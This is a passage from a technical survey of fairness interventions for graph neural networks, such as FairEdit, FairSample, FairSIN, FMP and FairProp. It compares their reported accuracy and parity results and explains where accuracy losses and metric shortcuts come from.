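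Its experiments partly support this. NIFTY drops edges and perturbs features, while FairVGNN masks the features that reveal the group. NIFTY and FairVGNN were less accurate than a plain GCN on Bail (by 5.2 and 2.8 points, respectively) and on Pokec-n (by 1.3 and 2.5 points). On Pokec-z, NIFTY matched the GCN but FairVGNN lost 5.1 points. With GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours' vectors, FairVGNN stayed within 0.6 points of plain GraphSAGE on all three graphs. The accuracy lost by filtering therefore depends on the network as well as the filter.

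Deleting edges also cannot give a node a neighbour from another group. The average user in Pokec-z has 19.2 neighbours, and only 0.9 of them live in the other region. Several methods therefore add information about the other group, with or without deleting edges.

### FairEdit: one edge at a time

Loveland, Pan and colleagues (2022) motivate *FairEdit* with the example of redlining, which kept ethnic groups in separate neighbourhoods. A graph of the residents therefore has too many within-group edges and lacks edges that would have formed in a fairer setting. Reweighting the existing edges cannot restore the missing ones.

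Loveland and colleagues' brute-force algorithm tries adding each missing edge and deleting each existing edge, one at a time, in each of the first ten epochs. It then keeps the single edit that gives the best counterfactual fairness, meaning the smallest share of nodes whose predicted label changes when their sensitive attribute is flipped. A graph of n nodes has n(n − 1) candidate edits, which is 900 million for Credit, and they did not run the algorithm on that graph.

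The faster version, FairEdit, uses gradients:

1. Propose a set of edits, adding cross-group edges with one probability and deleting within-group edges with another. The result is a changed graph G*.
2. Run the network M on both graphs and compute L = ‖M(G) − M(G*)‖₁, the total difference in its outputs.
3. Compute how strongly L responds to each proposed edit, and make the one edit with the largest response in absolute value.

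L measures how far the predictions move but not whether the gap between groups narrows, and taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. The method accounts for fairness only in the first step, where the candidate changes never include adding an edge within a group or removing one between groups.

The table compares FairEdit with standard training. APPNP is a network that predicts from each node's own features and then averages these predictions over the graph. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

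| Graph | Network | F1, plain | F1, FairEdit | ΔSP, plain | ΔSP, FairEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 64.6 | 69.2 | 40.6 | 44.8 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 74.9 | 68.4 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| German | APPNP | 77.2 | 73.4 | 24.1 | 34.3 |
| Bail | GCN | 77.3 | 81.3 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 77.8 | 82.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Bail | APPNP | 74.7 | 75.9 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Credit | GCN | 79.3 | 79.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
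| Credit | GraphSAGE | 82.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Credit | APPNP | 82.4 | 82.3 | 11.3 | 11.0 |

F1 rose in five of the nine comparisons and ΔSP fell in six, but both improved in only three. Loveland and colleagues do not report the variation between runs, so it is hard to tell which differences are real. If FairEdit makes ten edits, as the brute-force version does, it changes about one edge in 32,000 on Bail, which is too few to explain a four-point rise in F1.

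The brute-force version appears to do much better on Bail, cutting the GCN's ΔSP from 9.9 to 0.4 points, but the five figures reported for that run match those for the brute-force GraphSAGE run in all but one digit, which suggests a copying error.

Loveland and colleagues' plain GCN had a 41-point gap in its predictions on German, even though the groups there are spread evenly across the labels. This weakens their partial explanation for the weak results on German and Credit, which is that the even spread makes the data fair to begin with.

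### FairSample: new edges and a learned choice of neighbours

*FairSample* adds edges only between people from different groups who share a label. Random cross-group edges would also mix the neighbourhoods, but they would connect people with different labels, which makes labels harder for the classifier to predict.

Few nodes have a known label, so FairSample first trains a GCN to predict the missing labels and keeps the predictions made with more than 80% confidence. For each node with a known or predicted label, it then finds the nodes within two steps that have the same label but belong to the other group. It links the node to up to m of these, chosen at random, with m between 0 and 20. If there are none, it adds no edges for that node.

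During training, each node averages over a sample of its neighbours. FairSample draws k neighbours and discards any duplicates. The chance of drawing neighbour j for node i is proportional to

a₁ · (xᵢW)·(xⱼW) + a₂ · 1/nᵢ(sⱼ)

The first term is larger for neighbours whose features, after multiplication by a learned matrix W, resemble node i's. In the second, nᵢ(sⱼ) is the number of i's neighbours in j's group, so members of the rarer group are more likely to be sampled. All nodes share the weights a₁ and a₂, and training sets them to balance accuracy against parity. Drawing a sample has no useful derivative, so FairSample trains the sampler by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's loss, which includes a parity penalty, as the signal.

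For a node with nine within-group neighbours and one cross-group neighbour, the second term alone gives each within-group neighbour a weight of 1/9 and the cross-group neighbour a weight of 1, so half of all draws pick the cross-group neighbour. But after ten draws and the removal of duplicates, the sample contains on average 3.9 within-group neighbours and one cross-group neighbour, so only about 20% of it is cross-group. If the first step has added four cross-group edges, the averages are 3.9 and 3.3, which is close to balance, so the sampler depends on the added edges to reach a balanced neighbourhood.

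The table compares FairSample with two networks trained for accuracy alone: GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours uniformly, and a graph attention network (GAT). The results are averages over five random splits. Training uses 500 labelled nodes on the Pokec graphs and half of the labelled nodes on NBA.

| Graph (attribute) | Accuracy, GAT | Accuracy, GraphSAGE | Accuracy, FairSample | ΔSP, GAT | ΔSP, GraphSAGE | ΔSP, FairSample |
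|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (nationality) | 71.4 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Pokec-n (region) | 65.4 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Pokec-z (region) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Pokec-n (gender) | 68.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Pokec-z (gender) | 65.1 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Compared with GAT, accuracy rose on three graphs and fell on two, with the largest loss, 3.6 points, on NBA. Compared with GraphSAGE, accuracy changed by less than a point on every Pokec graph. Fairness improved most clearly on Pokec-z with region as the attribute, where ΔSP fell from 6.6 to 1.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy. On NBA, ΔSP varied between runs by more than its average, so the comparison there is weak evidence.

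*FairSample* took the best validation accuracy that any method reached, accepted every setting within 5% of it, and chose the accepted setting with the smallest gap. A loss of a few points in accuracy therefore partly results from this selection rule.

*FairSample* also includes a test on LinkedIn data from 40,000 alumni of one American university. The sensitive attribute was seniority, and the task was to predict whether a person is suited to work in health care. Only relative results are public. FairSample was 1.9 points more accurate than GAT, and its ΔSP was 6.8 points lower.

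Adding cross-group edges requires knowing who belongs to which group. When the experimenters flipped 22% of the group labels at random, ΔSP on NBA rose from 6.2 to 10.1 points. On the Pokec graphs it changed by less than a point.

### FairSIN: estimating the neighbours that are missing

FairSIN leaves the edges alone in its main version. Before message passing, it adds to each node's features an estimate of what its cross-group neighbours look like:

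x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + δ · MLP(xᵢ)

The MLP learns from the nodes that have at least one cross-group neighbour. Training minimises the squared difference between the MLP's output for each of these nodes and the average feature vector of the node's cross-group neighbours. The MLP then uses each node's own features to produce an estimate for every node, including those with no cross-group neighbours. The setting δ controls how much of the estimate to add.

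Suppose a feature averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and that neighbours are typical of their groups. If the estimate were exact, δ = 1 would add 1 to the feature for members of group 0 and leave group 1 unchanged, so both groups would average 1 and the gap would be zero. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − δ, so δ = 2 would reverse it.

The estimate cannot be exact, because the MLP infers the group from the node's own features. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the best possible estimate averages about 0.60 in group 0 and 0.40 in group 1. With δ = 1, the gap falls only from 1 to 0.80, and closing it requires δ of about 5. This may be why ΔSP on the Pokec graphs kept improving as δ rose to 10. Accuracy fell at large δ, and *FairSIN* calls δ = 1 the best compromise on these graphs.

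*FairSIN* describes the added term as extra non-sensitive information. For any one node, though, the term is estimated from features the network already has. It can pass on a pattern learned from nodes with more cross-group neighbors, but it cannot add new facts about the person.

FairSIN comes in three versions:

- FairSIN-G changes edge weights instead of features. It gives each cross-group edge a weight of 1 + δ and leaves within-group edges at 1.
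- FairSIN-F adds the estimate to the input features once, before training.
- The full FairSIN adds a separate estimate in every layer and trains the network against an adversary that tries to predict each node's group from its final vector.

FairSIN-G raises the weight of cross-group edges instead of lowering the weight of same-group ones. Like the down-weighting rules, it does little for a node without cross-group neighbours. In Pokec-z, the average node has 0.9 cross-group neighbours out of 19.2, so the added weight δ would have to be about 19 for the two groups to carry equal weight. *FairSIN* searched only up to 10.

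The table gives the results with a GCN as the underlying network, averaged over five runs.

| Graph | Version | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Plain GCN | 87.6 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Bail | FairSIN-G | 85.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Bail | FairSIN-F | 87.6 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Bail | FairSIN | 87.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Pokec-n | Plain GCN | 68.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Pokec-n | FairSIN-G | 68.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
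| Pokec-n | FairSIN-F | 68.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | FairSIN | 69.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pokec-z | Plain GCN | 66.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Pokec-z | FairSIN-G | 65.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Pokec-z | FairSIN-F | 66.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Pokec-z | FairSIN | 67.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Up-weighting cross-group edges lowered accuracy on all three graphs and barely changed the gap on Bail and Pokec-z. Adding the estimate to the features narrowed the gap more and kept accuracy within 0.6 points of the GCN. The full model was more accurate than the plain network on every graph, whether the network was a GCN, GraphSAGE, or GIN (another GNN design). But only three of these nine gains exceed the plain network's variation between runs, so the evidence is stronger for no loss of accuracy than for a gain.

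Ye and colleagues warn that good ΔSP and ΔEO values can hide a side effect on false positive rates, which *FairSIN* does not report for these three graphs.

### FMP: a correction inside each aggregation step

FMP, short for fair message passing, keeps the graph as it is and changes what happens during aggregation. Jiang and colleagues, who also derived the condition for bias amplification, first use an MLP to turn each node's features into a score for each label. With X̂ for these initial scores and F for the final ones, they look for the F that minimises

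(λₛ/2) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ‖ fᵢ/√(dᵢ+1) − fⱼ/√(dⱼ+1) ‖² + ½ ‖F − X̂‖² + λ_f ‖gᵀ softmax(F)‖₁

The first term, the smoothness objective, makes linked nodes alike. The second keeps the result near the initial scores. The third is the fairness objective. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and g has an entry 1/n₁ for each node in group 1 and −1/n₀ for each node in group 0, so gᵀ softmax(F) is the gap between the groups' average probabilities for each label. For the ten loan applicants in the first section, these averages were 0.64 and 0.36 for a positive prediction. The gap is 0.28 for each of the two labels, so the third term is 0.56 times λ_f.

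One layer of FMP takes one step towards the minimum. It stores a vector u with one entry per label, which accumulates the gap over the layers:

1. Aggregate as usual: X_agg = γX̂ + (1 − γ)ÃF, where Ã is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix and γ = 1/(1 + λₛ). (The paper prints λ_f here, but the derivation requires λₛ.)
2. Make a provisional correction to X_agg using the current u.
3. Measure the gap that remains in the corrected scores, multiply it by β = 1/(2γ) and add it to u.
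4. Limit every entry of u to the range from −λ_f to λ_f.
5. Correct X_agg again, this time with the new u, to get the layer's output.

If group 1 has the higher average probability of a positive prediction, the correction lowers its members' scores for the positive label and raises those of group 0. With two labels, the size of a node's correction is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of a positive prediction. The correction is about five times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95. It therefore mostly affects people whose predictions are uncertain, where it reduces accuracy least.

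However, the correction is also proportional to the entries of g, which are tiny in a large graph. If u starts at zero, ten layers can shift the difference between a node's two scores by at most about 28 times the gap, divided by the size of the node's group. In Pokec-z the smaller group has about 24,000 members, so a gap of 0.1 gives a shift of about 0.0001, which changes almost no predictions. Either the code scales the correction differently from the printed formulas, or the improvement in the table below has another cause.

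Jiang and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, training on half of the nodes.

| Network | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (no edges) | 70.5 | 1.6 | 72.5 | 1.5 | 65.6 | 22.4 |
| GCN | 71.8 | 3.3 | 73.1 | 3.5 | 61.9 | 23.7 |
| APPNP | 66.9 | 3.9 | 69.8 | 2.0 | 63.8 | 26.5 |
| FMP | 70.5 | 0.8 | 72.2 | 0.7 | 73.3 | 18.9 |

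FMP was 1.3 points less accurate than the GCN on Pokec-z and 0.9 points less accurate on Pokec-n, but 11.4 points more accurate on NBA. The MLP, which ignores the edges, was as accurate as FMP on both Pokec graphs. The gain on NBA is hard to attribute to a fairness correction. Without the correction, FMP's aggregation step has the same form as APPNP's, yet FMP was 9.5 points more accurate than APPNP on NBA.

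### FairProp: equal group averages after every step

*FairProp*, from October 2026, builds on the same idea but replaces the penalty with a strict requirement. It points out that the softmax makes FMP's fairness term non-convex, so the layers are not guaranteed to approach the best solution. It also finds that FMP's balance of accuracy and fairness is very sensitive to the settings.

FairProp keeps the first two terms of the objective, which are the ones that APPNP minimises, and requires the groups' average vectors to be equal. After each averaging step, it shifts every node v in group k:

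h_v ← h_v + h̄ − h̄ₖ

Here h̄ is the average over all nodes and h̄ₖ is the average over the node's own group. Each group's average then equals the overall average. The objective is now convex and the constraint is simple, so the layers provably converge to a unique best solution.

For two groups, the shift moves every node towards the other group's average. This is the same as multiplying by I − zzᵀ, where z is the unit vector that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use in their model. Their extra term reduces the gap gradually as the diffusion proceeds, while FairProp removes it after every step.

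When the groups differ in size, shifting both to the overall average moves the smaller one further. With 900 nodes averaging 0.8 and 100 nodes averaging 0.2, the overall average is 0.74, so the large group moves down by 0.06 and the small group moves up by 0.54. *FairProp* concludes from a simple one-dimensional case that with a single shift after the last layer, the accuracy loss falls almost entirely on the minority. Shifting after every step lets later averaging over the graph smooth out the correction.

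Two groups can have the same average score but different rates of positive predictions. Suppose four people in one group score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four in another score 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, but if a score above 0 means a positive prediction, the rates are 25% and 75%. *FairProp* proves a bound on the gap between the groups' average probabilities, with one term for the distance between the group averages and one for the spread within each group. It offers an optional penalty on the spread, but the main experiments use only the shift.

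The table compares FairProp with APPNP, the network it modifies, over 20 runs.

| Graph | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | ΔSP, APPNP | ΔSP, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on each of the four graphs, and ΔSP shrank by a factor of 5 to 33. This is the cleanest comparison among the methods that add or correct, because the two networks differ only in the shift and the drop in ΔSP is far larger than the variation between runs. On Bail, however, APPNP is only 67% accurate, while the plain GCN in *FairSIN* reaches 88%, so it is unclear how much accuracy a stronger network would lose with the shift. The comparison also leaves out ΔEO.

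*FairProp* and FMP need every node's group at prediction time because the correction is part of the network. FairSIN-F needs the groups only to train its MLP.

### Reweighting through attention

Attention can also give cross-group neighbours more weight without adding edges. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, attention trained only for accuracy did not reliably narrow the gap. GAT's ΔSP was 2.4 points on Pokec-z, against 3.3 for the GCN, but 3.7 on Pokec-n, against 3.5. FairGAT, which Kose and Shen introduced in 2024, modifies the attention weights to reduce disparity, guided by a bound on the gap between the groups' average predictions. *FairProp* shows that this bound contains a factor that grows with the square root of the number of nodes, so it gives little information about large graphs. In *FairProp*'s link prediction tests, FairGAT had a larger gap than plain APPNP on two of three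 citation graphs.

### Rewiring for accuracy and its side effect

Outside fairness research, researchers change edges, or "rewire" the graph, to reduce two problems that limit accuracy. In over-smoothing, node vectors become too alike after many layers. In over-squashing, information from many distant nodes has to pass through a few edges and gets lost.

Wang, Fesser and Weber (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring*, found that classical rewiring methods reinforced the bias already present in the graph, improving accuracy but reducing fairness. Rewiring of this kind might have been expected to help fairness, because over-squashing often occurs where few links join two communities, and adding links there would mix the groups if each community consists mostly of one group.

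The amplification condition suggests one way this can happen. If rewiring raises the number of neighbours from 10 to 20 but leaves sensitive homophily at 95%, the amplification value for two equal groups rises from 9.1 to 17.2.

Wang and colleagues propose a metric called topological bias, which measures bias in the graph's links separately from bias in the node features. ΔSP cannot separate the two because it reflects the links, the features and the trained weights together. Wang and colleagues then add a fairness constraint to classical rewiring techniques to limit topological bias, and report that the constrained version balances fairness and accuracy effectively. They note that earlier "fair rewiring" methods, which perturb edges to reduce bias, can lower accuracy. Their own method starts with rewiring that already improves accuracy and restricts the changes that would make the groups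 easier to separate.

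## Where the accuracy loss comes from

Compared with a plain GNN, the fairness methods described so far lost between zero and several points of accuracy, and a few appeared to gain some. These differences have three causes. Removing edges discards information about the labels. When the groups have different true rates of positive labels, statistical parity can force any classifier to make mistakes. And on a dataset with mostly positive labels, accuracy can stay high even if the classifier predicts a positive label for almost everyone.

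### Label information lost with the edges

Averaging over neighbours removes individual variation, which makes a node's group, and often its label, easier to predict. This is why rewiring for accuracy could raise accuracy and bias together. Deleting edges weakens the effect on both group and label prediction.

How much label information a node loses depends on how many neighbours remain and how often they share its label. *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Merchant and Castillo, 2023) lists a label homophily of 74% for Pokec-z. The following illustration uses that figure, but everything else in it is invented.

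Suppose a feature averages 0 among nodes with label 0 and 1 among nodes with label 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the two labels are equally common. A node averages its own value, with weight 1, and those of its neighbours, with weight wⱼ for neighbour j. If each neighbour shares the node's label with probability h, the signal-to-noise ratio after averaging is about

(1 + (2h − 1) Σⱼ wⱼ) / √(1 + (1 + h(1 − h)) Σⱼ wⱼ²)

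The numerator is the distance between the two labels' averages. Each neighbour adds 2h − 1 to it, because neighbours with the other label reduce it. The denominator is the spread, which includes the term h(1 − h) because the mix of labels among the neighbours varies from node to node. Dividing both by the total weight would not change the ratio. The table applies the formula to the node from earlier sections with nine within-group neighbours and one cross-group neighbour. Its last column repeats the amplification value for the group, which measures how much the average reveals about membership.

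| What the node averages | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy on the label | Amplification value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten neighbours | 1.61 | 79% | 7.4 |
| Nine within-group neighbours at half weight, one at full weight | 1.65 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Three neighbours (FairDrop's average at δ = 0.25) | 1.14 | 72% | 1.6 |
| 1.8 neighbours (FairDrop's average at δ = 0.4) | 1.05 | 70% | 0.4 |
| Only itself | 1.00 | 69% | 1.0 |

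The ten neighbours raise accuracy from 69% to 79%, and dropping edges at δ = 0.25 loses about three quarters of that gain. Halving the weights of the within-group edges doesn't reduce accuracy here. When a quarter of the neighbours have the other label, a plain average gives the neighbours too much weight (the best weight would be about 0.4), so their weight can be reduced somewhat before accuracy falls. That may be part of why mild down-weighting seems to lose less accuracy than deletion.

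The illustration probably overstates the loss. Real neighbours resemble each other in ways the formula doesn't include, so averaging them reduces noise less, and dropping edges to them lowers accuracy less. A method that restores all the edges for prediction, as ordinary dropout does, also avoids the direct loss, so its only loss comes from training on noisier averages.

The kind of edge matters as well as the number. Within-group edges carry more label information than cross-group edges only to the extent that group and label are related. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have label 1, and people link without regard to the label, a within-group edge joins two equal labels 52% of the time and a cross-group edge 48%. With rates of 90% and 10%, the figures are 82% and 18%, and if a node had only cross-group neighbours, most of them would have the wrong label. Credit is closer to the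 first case, since its cross-group edges join equal labels about two thirds of the time. But three such neighbours would still give only 68% accuracy in the illustration, slightly worse than ignoring the neighbours.

### Mistakes that statistical parity requires

Some accuracy loss has nothing to do with edges. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier with ΔSP = 0 satisfies

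error₀ + error₁ ≥ | P(y = 1 | s = 0) − P(y = 1 | s = 1) |

where error₀ and error₁ are the shares of wrong predictions in the two groups. The right-hand side is the difference in base rates, meaning the groups' true shares of positive labels.

Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the true share of positives only through mistakes, so the group's error rate is at least the difference between the two. When ΔSP = 0, both groups have the same share of positive predictions, r. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the groups' error rates are at least |0.6 − r| and |0.4 − r|, which sum to at least 0.2. The table shows three choices of r.

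| Share of positive predictions, r | Least error, group with 60% | Least error, group with 40% | Best accuracy, equal groups | Best accuracy if the second group is 9% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 90% | 82% |

With equal groups, accuracy falls by ten points however the errors are split between them. When one group is a small minority, a classifier tuned for overall accuracy does best by making all its errors in that group. It then loses under two points of overall accuracy but gets a fifth of the minority wrong. Zhao and Gordon stress that their bound counts both groups equally, so overall error can be low even when the smaller group's error is high. At least one group must have an error rate of half the base-rate difference or more.

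If ΔSP is small but not zero, the bound falls to the base-rate difference minus ΔSP. In the example, with a ΔSP of 5 points, the two groups' error rates would still add up to at least 15 points.

A perfect classifier does not have to lose accuracy to bring ΔEO to 0, because its true positive rate is already 100% in both groups. Among the ten loan applicants in the first section, the two groups' base rates differ by 0.2, so even perfect predictions leave a ΔSP of 0.2. Removing that gap requires a wrong prediction, such as approving J, who is a bad risk.

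When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both equality of odds and predictive rate parity. Predictive rate parity requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, a 2019 paper that restates the bound, also cites this earlier result.

### How much of the measured loss the bound explains

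The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the error that a fairness method adds. A classifier that already makes many mistakes may be able to reach parity by making different ones. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, a difference of 19.7 points. A neural network without any fairness term already had error rates for men and women that summed to 27.5 points, so the bound did not require it to make more errors to reach parity.

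It did get worse as they strengthened an adversary trained to recover gender from the network's last hidden layer:

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

The first 15.7-point reduction in ΔSP lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and the next 0.4-point reduction lowers it by another 3.5. Some of this pattern would be expected of any good classifier. Switching the prediction for a person whose true chance of a positive label is p loses |2p − 1| correct predictions on average. That is 0.1 for someone at 55% and 0.9 for someone at 95%, so switching predictions near the threshold loses the least accuracy. The larger loss at the end probably has more to do with the adversary, which at that strength erases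 useful information while barely reducing ΔSP.

The same reasoning applies to graphs such as Pokec-z, where a plain GCN misclassifies about 30% of users. Given the group sizes, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 47 percentage points. The bound would rule out the GCN's accuracy at ΔSP = 0 only if the groups' base rates differed by more than that. When a method loses several points of accuracy on Pokec-z, the bound is therefore unlikely to be the reason, and lost label signal or a poorly trained network is a better guess.

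### When a fair graph can be estimated without loss

*Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* reaches a similar conditional result for a different task, recovering an unknown graph. The paper measures accuracy by how close the estimate is to the true adjacency matrix, and it does not classify nodes.

The method measures a graph's bias R as the squared difference between the average edge weight within groups and the average across groups, averaged over pairs of groups. It then searches for the sparsest graph that fits the data and has a bias of at most τ². If the true graph S* already meets this limit, the guarantee on the estimation error is the same as without the fairness constraint. If S* exceeds it, every allowed estimate must differ from S* by at least

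½ · N_min · √G · (√R(S*) − τ)

where N_min is the size of the smallest group, G is the number of groups, and the difference is the sum of absolute differences over all entries of the matrix. No amount of data removes this error, because the constraint excludes the true graph.

The formula shows that some error is unavoidable but gives little indication of how much. For two groups of 20 nodes with an average edge weight of 0.2 within groups and 0.05 between them, √R = 0.15. If τ is 0.05, the minimum error is 1.4, while the entries of the true matrix sum to 192. Moving the averages that much closer would actually produce a far larger error.

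Simulations with 40 nodes and 100,000 observations per node agree with the theory. When half of the true graph's edges crossed between groups, estimates with a group-level constraint were about as accurate as unconstrained ones. As that share moved towards 20% or 80%, the constrained estimates became fairer but less accurate. A second guarantee covers a stricter measure, which requires every node to have balanced connections. Under this measure, the error the constraint forces is larger by a factor of √N for the same measured bias, where N is the number of nodes.

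In another simulation, the true graph was fair, but the data came from a version of it with inflated within-group weights. As the inflation grew, unconstrained estimation became less accurate and less fair. One constrained method stayed competitive in accuracy and had far less bias.

None of this carries over directly to node classification. A friendship network with 95% sensitive homophily is biased by this measure, so a fair version must differ from it. That difference may also hurt the prediction of a user's working field, depending on the label signal in the edges, which these guarantees don't cover.

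### Accuracy that only looks preserved

A classifier that predicts "positive" for everyone has no gap between groups. Its accuracy is poor on a balanced dataset, but on Credit it is 78%, which is higher than the plain GCN's accuracy in several papers. Ye and colleagues call closing the gap this way the "FPR shortcut". They reran seven fairness methods on Credit and the two Pokec graphs, with the original code and recommended settings, and reported the false positive rate next to the usual metrics.

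Three of the seven methods have not been described yet. FairINV infers groups without group labels and looks for predictions that hold across them. DAB-GNN separates several kinds of bias inside the network and aligns the groups' distributions. FairGP is a graph transformer that limits attention to parts of the graph. The last row of the table gives the constant classifier's scores, calculated from the share of positive labels. EDITS ran out of memory on Pokec.

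| Method | Accuracy, Credit | AUC, Credit | ΔSP, Credit | FPR, Credit | FPR, Pokec-n | FPR, Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7 | 74.1 | 14.6 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| FairGNN (Dai and Wang) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 8.6 | 46.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 71.6 | 11.5 | 42.7 | – | – |
| FairVGNN | 70.8 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 59.0 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 72.0 | 0.5 | 99.8 | 23.9 | 38.5 |
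| FairINV | 57.4 | 71.1 | 4.9 | 70.9 | 23.8 | 26.6 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 62.2 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 32.5 | 29.9 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 64.2 | 0.7 | 84.7 | 19.0 | 32.3 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 74.5 | 5.1 | 41.5 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| "Positive" for everyone | 78 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Credit, FairSIN has an accuracy of 77.88%, an F1 of 87.56%, a ΔSP of 0.52 points and a false positive rate of 99.76%. A classifier that labels every user positive would score 78%, 87.6%, 0 and 100%. Of the roughly 7,500 users in the test set, about 1,650 have a negative label. FairSIN correctly identified about four of them, and the plain GCN about 890. The average of the accuracies on positive and negative users is 50% for FairSIN, the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the GCN and 69% for FairGSE.

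FairSIN's AUC of 72% means its probabilities still rank users almost as well as the GCN's, but nearly all of FairSIN's probabilities are above 0.5. A different threshold would make the classifier more useful, though the published ΔSP would no longer apply.

The five methods with the smallest ΔSP on Credit all have a false positive rate above 70%. ΔSP and ΔEO don't reveal this, and neither would the stricter equality of odds, because the rate is equally high in both groups. EDITS and FairGSE, the two methods that change edges to improve fairness, stay near the GCN's false positive rate but leave more of the gap between groups. False positive rates vary a lot between runs (by 22 points for FairGNN), so only the largest differences mean much.

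Ye and colleagues were comparing other methods with their own, so their results call for some caution. The accuracy, F1 and false positive rate they report are arithmetically consistent for FairSIN, DAB-GNN and FairGP, but not for FairVGNN. FairVGNN's accuracy on Credit is identical to its AUC, including the variation between runs, while its F1 and false positive rate imply an accuracy of about 78%, so the reported accuracy is probably a copying error.

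The shortcut's effect on people depends on what a positive label means. Ye and colleagues take it to mean default and conclude that FairSIN flags nearly every customer as a defaulter. Merchant and Castillo list the label as "No Default", which fits better with a positive share of 78%. If that is right, the classifier would miss nearly everyone who goes on to default.

On the Pokec graphs, 51% and 54% of labels are positive, so predicting "positive" for everyone would be 19 and 16 points less accurate than the GCN, respectively. On Pokec-n, no method's false positive rate exceeded the GCN's by more than about five points. On Pokec-z, FairVGNN's false positive rate reached 59%, and its accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 69.6% for the GCN. The same drift towards positive predictions lowered accuracy here but had no visible effect on accuracy on Credit.

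A fairness method can also look worse on Credit than it is. In *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025), a plain GCN has 78.1% accuracy and an F1 of 86.8% on Credit, while all seven fairness methods are less accurate, at 68.7% to 74.8%. FairGLite, which has the smallest fairness gaps, reaches 74.3% accuracy and an F1 of 82.5%. Since 78% of labels are positive, these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 70% for the GCN and 40% for FairGLite. The GCN is almost four points more accurate because it labels more people positive, but FairGLite is better at separating users with positive and negative labels.

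### Eight interventions under one protocol

Merchant and Castillo set out to compare fairness methods on equal terms, since published results differ in data splits, stopping rules and tuning. They tested eight interventions with a GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN on the German, Credit, Pokec-z and Penn94 datasets. Penn94 is a Facebook friendship network with gender as the sensitive attribute and graduation year as the label. The paper calls ΔSP "disparity" and ΔEO "inequality", and it measures accuracy by AUC, on which a classifier that gives every node the same label cannot score well.

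Two of the interventions separate the effect of edges from that of features. Both use PFR, a transformation that places people with similar ranks in different groups close together. For example, it treats the largest loan applicants among men and among women as comparable. PFR-X transforms only the features. PFR-A leaves the features alone and rebuilds the graph:

1. It computes a vector for each node from random walks on the original graph.
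2. It applies PFR to these vectors.
3. It links nodes that are among each other's nearest neighbours, keeping each node's number of edges close to the original.

The results with a GCN are averages over five runs.

| Graph | AUC, original | AUC, new edges (PFR-A) | AUC, new features (PFR-X) | ΔSP, original | ΔSP, new edges | ΔSP, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.7 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
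| Credit | 72.0 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Penn94 | 76.1 | 69.0 | 79.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Pokec-z | 70.1 | 66.0 | 61.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

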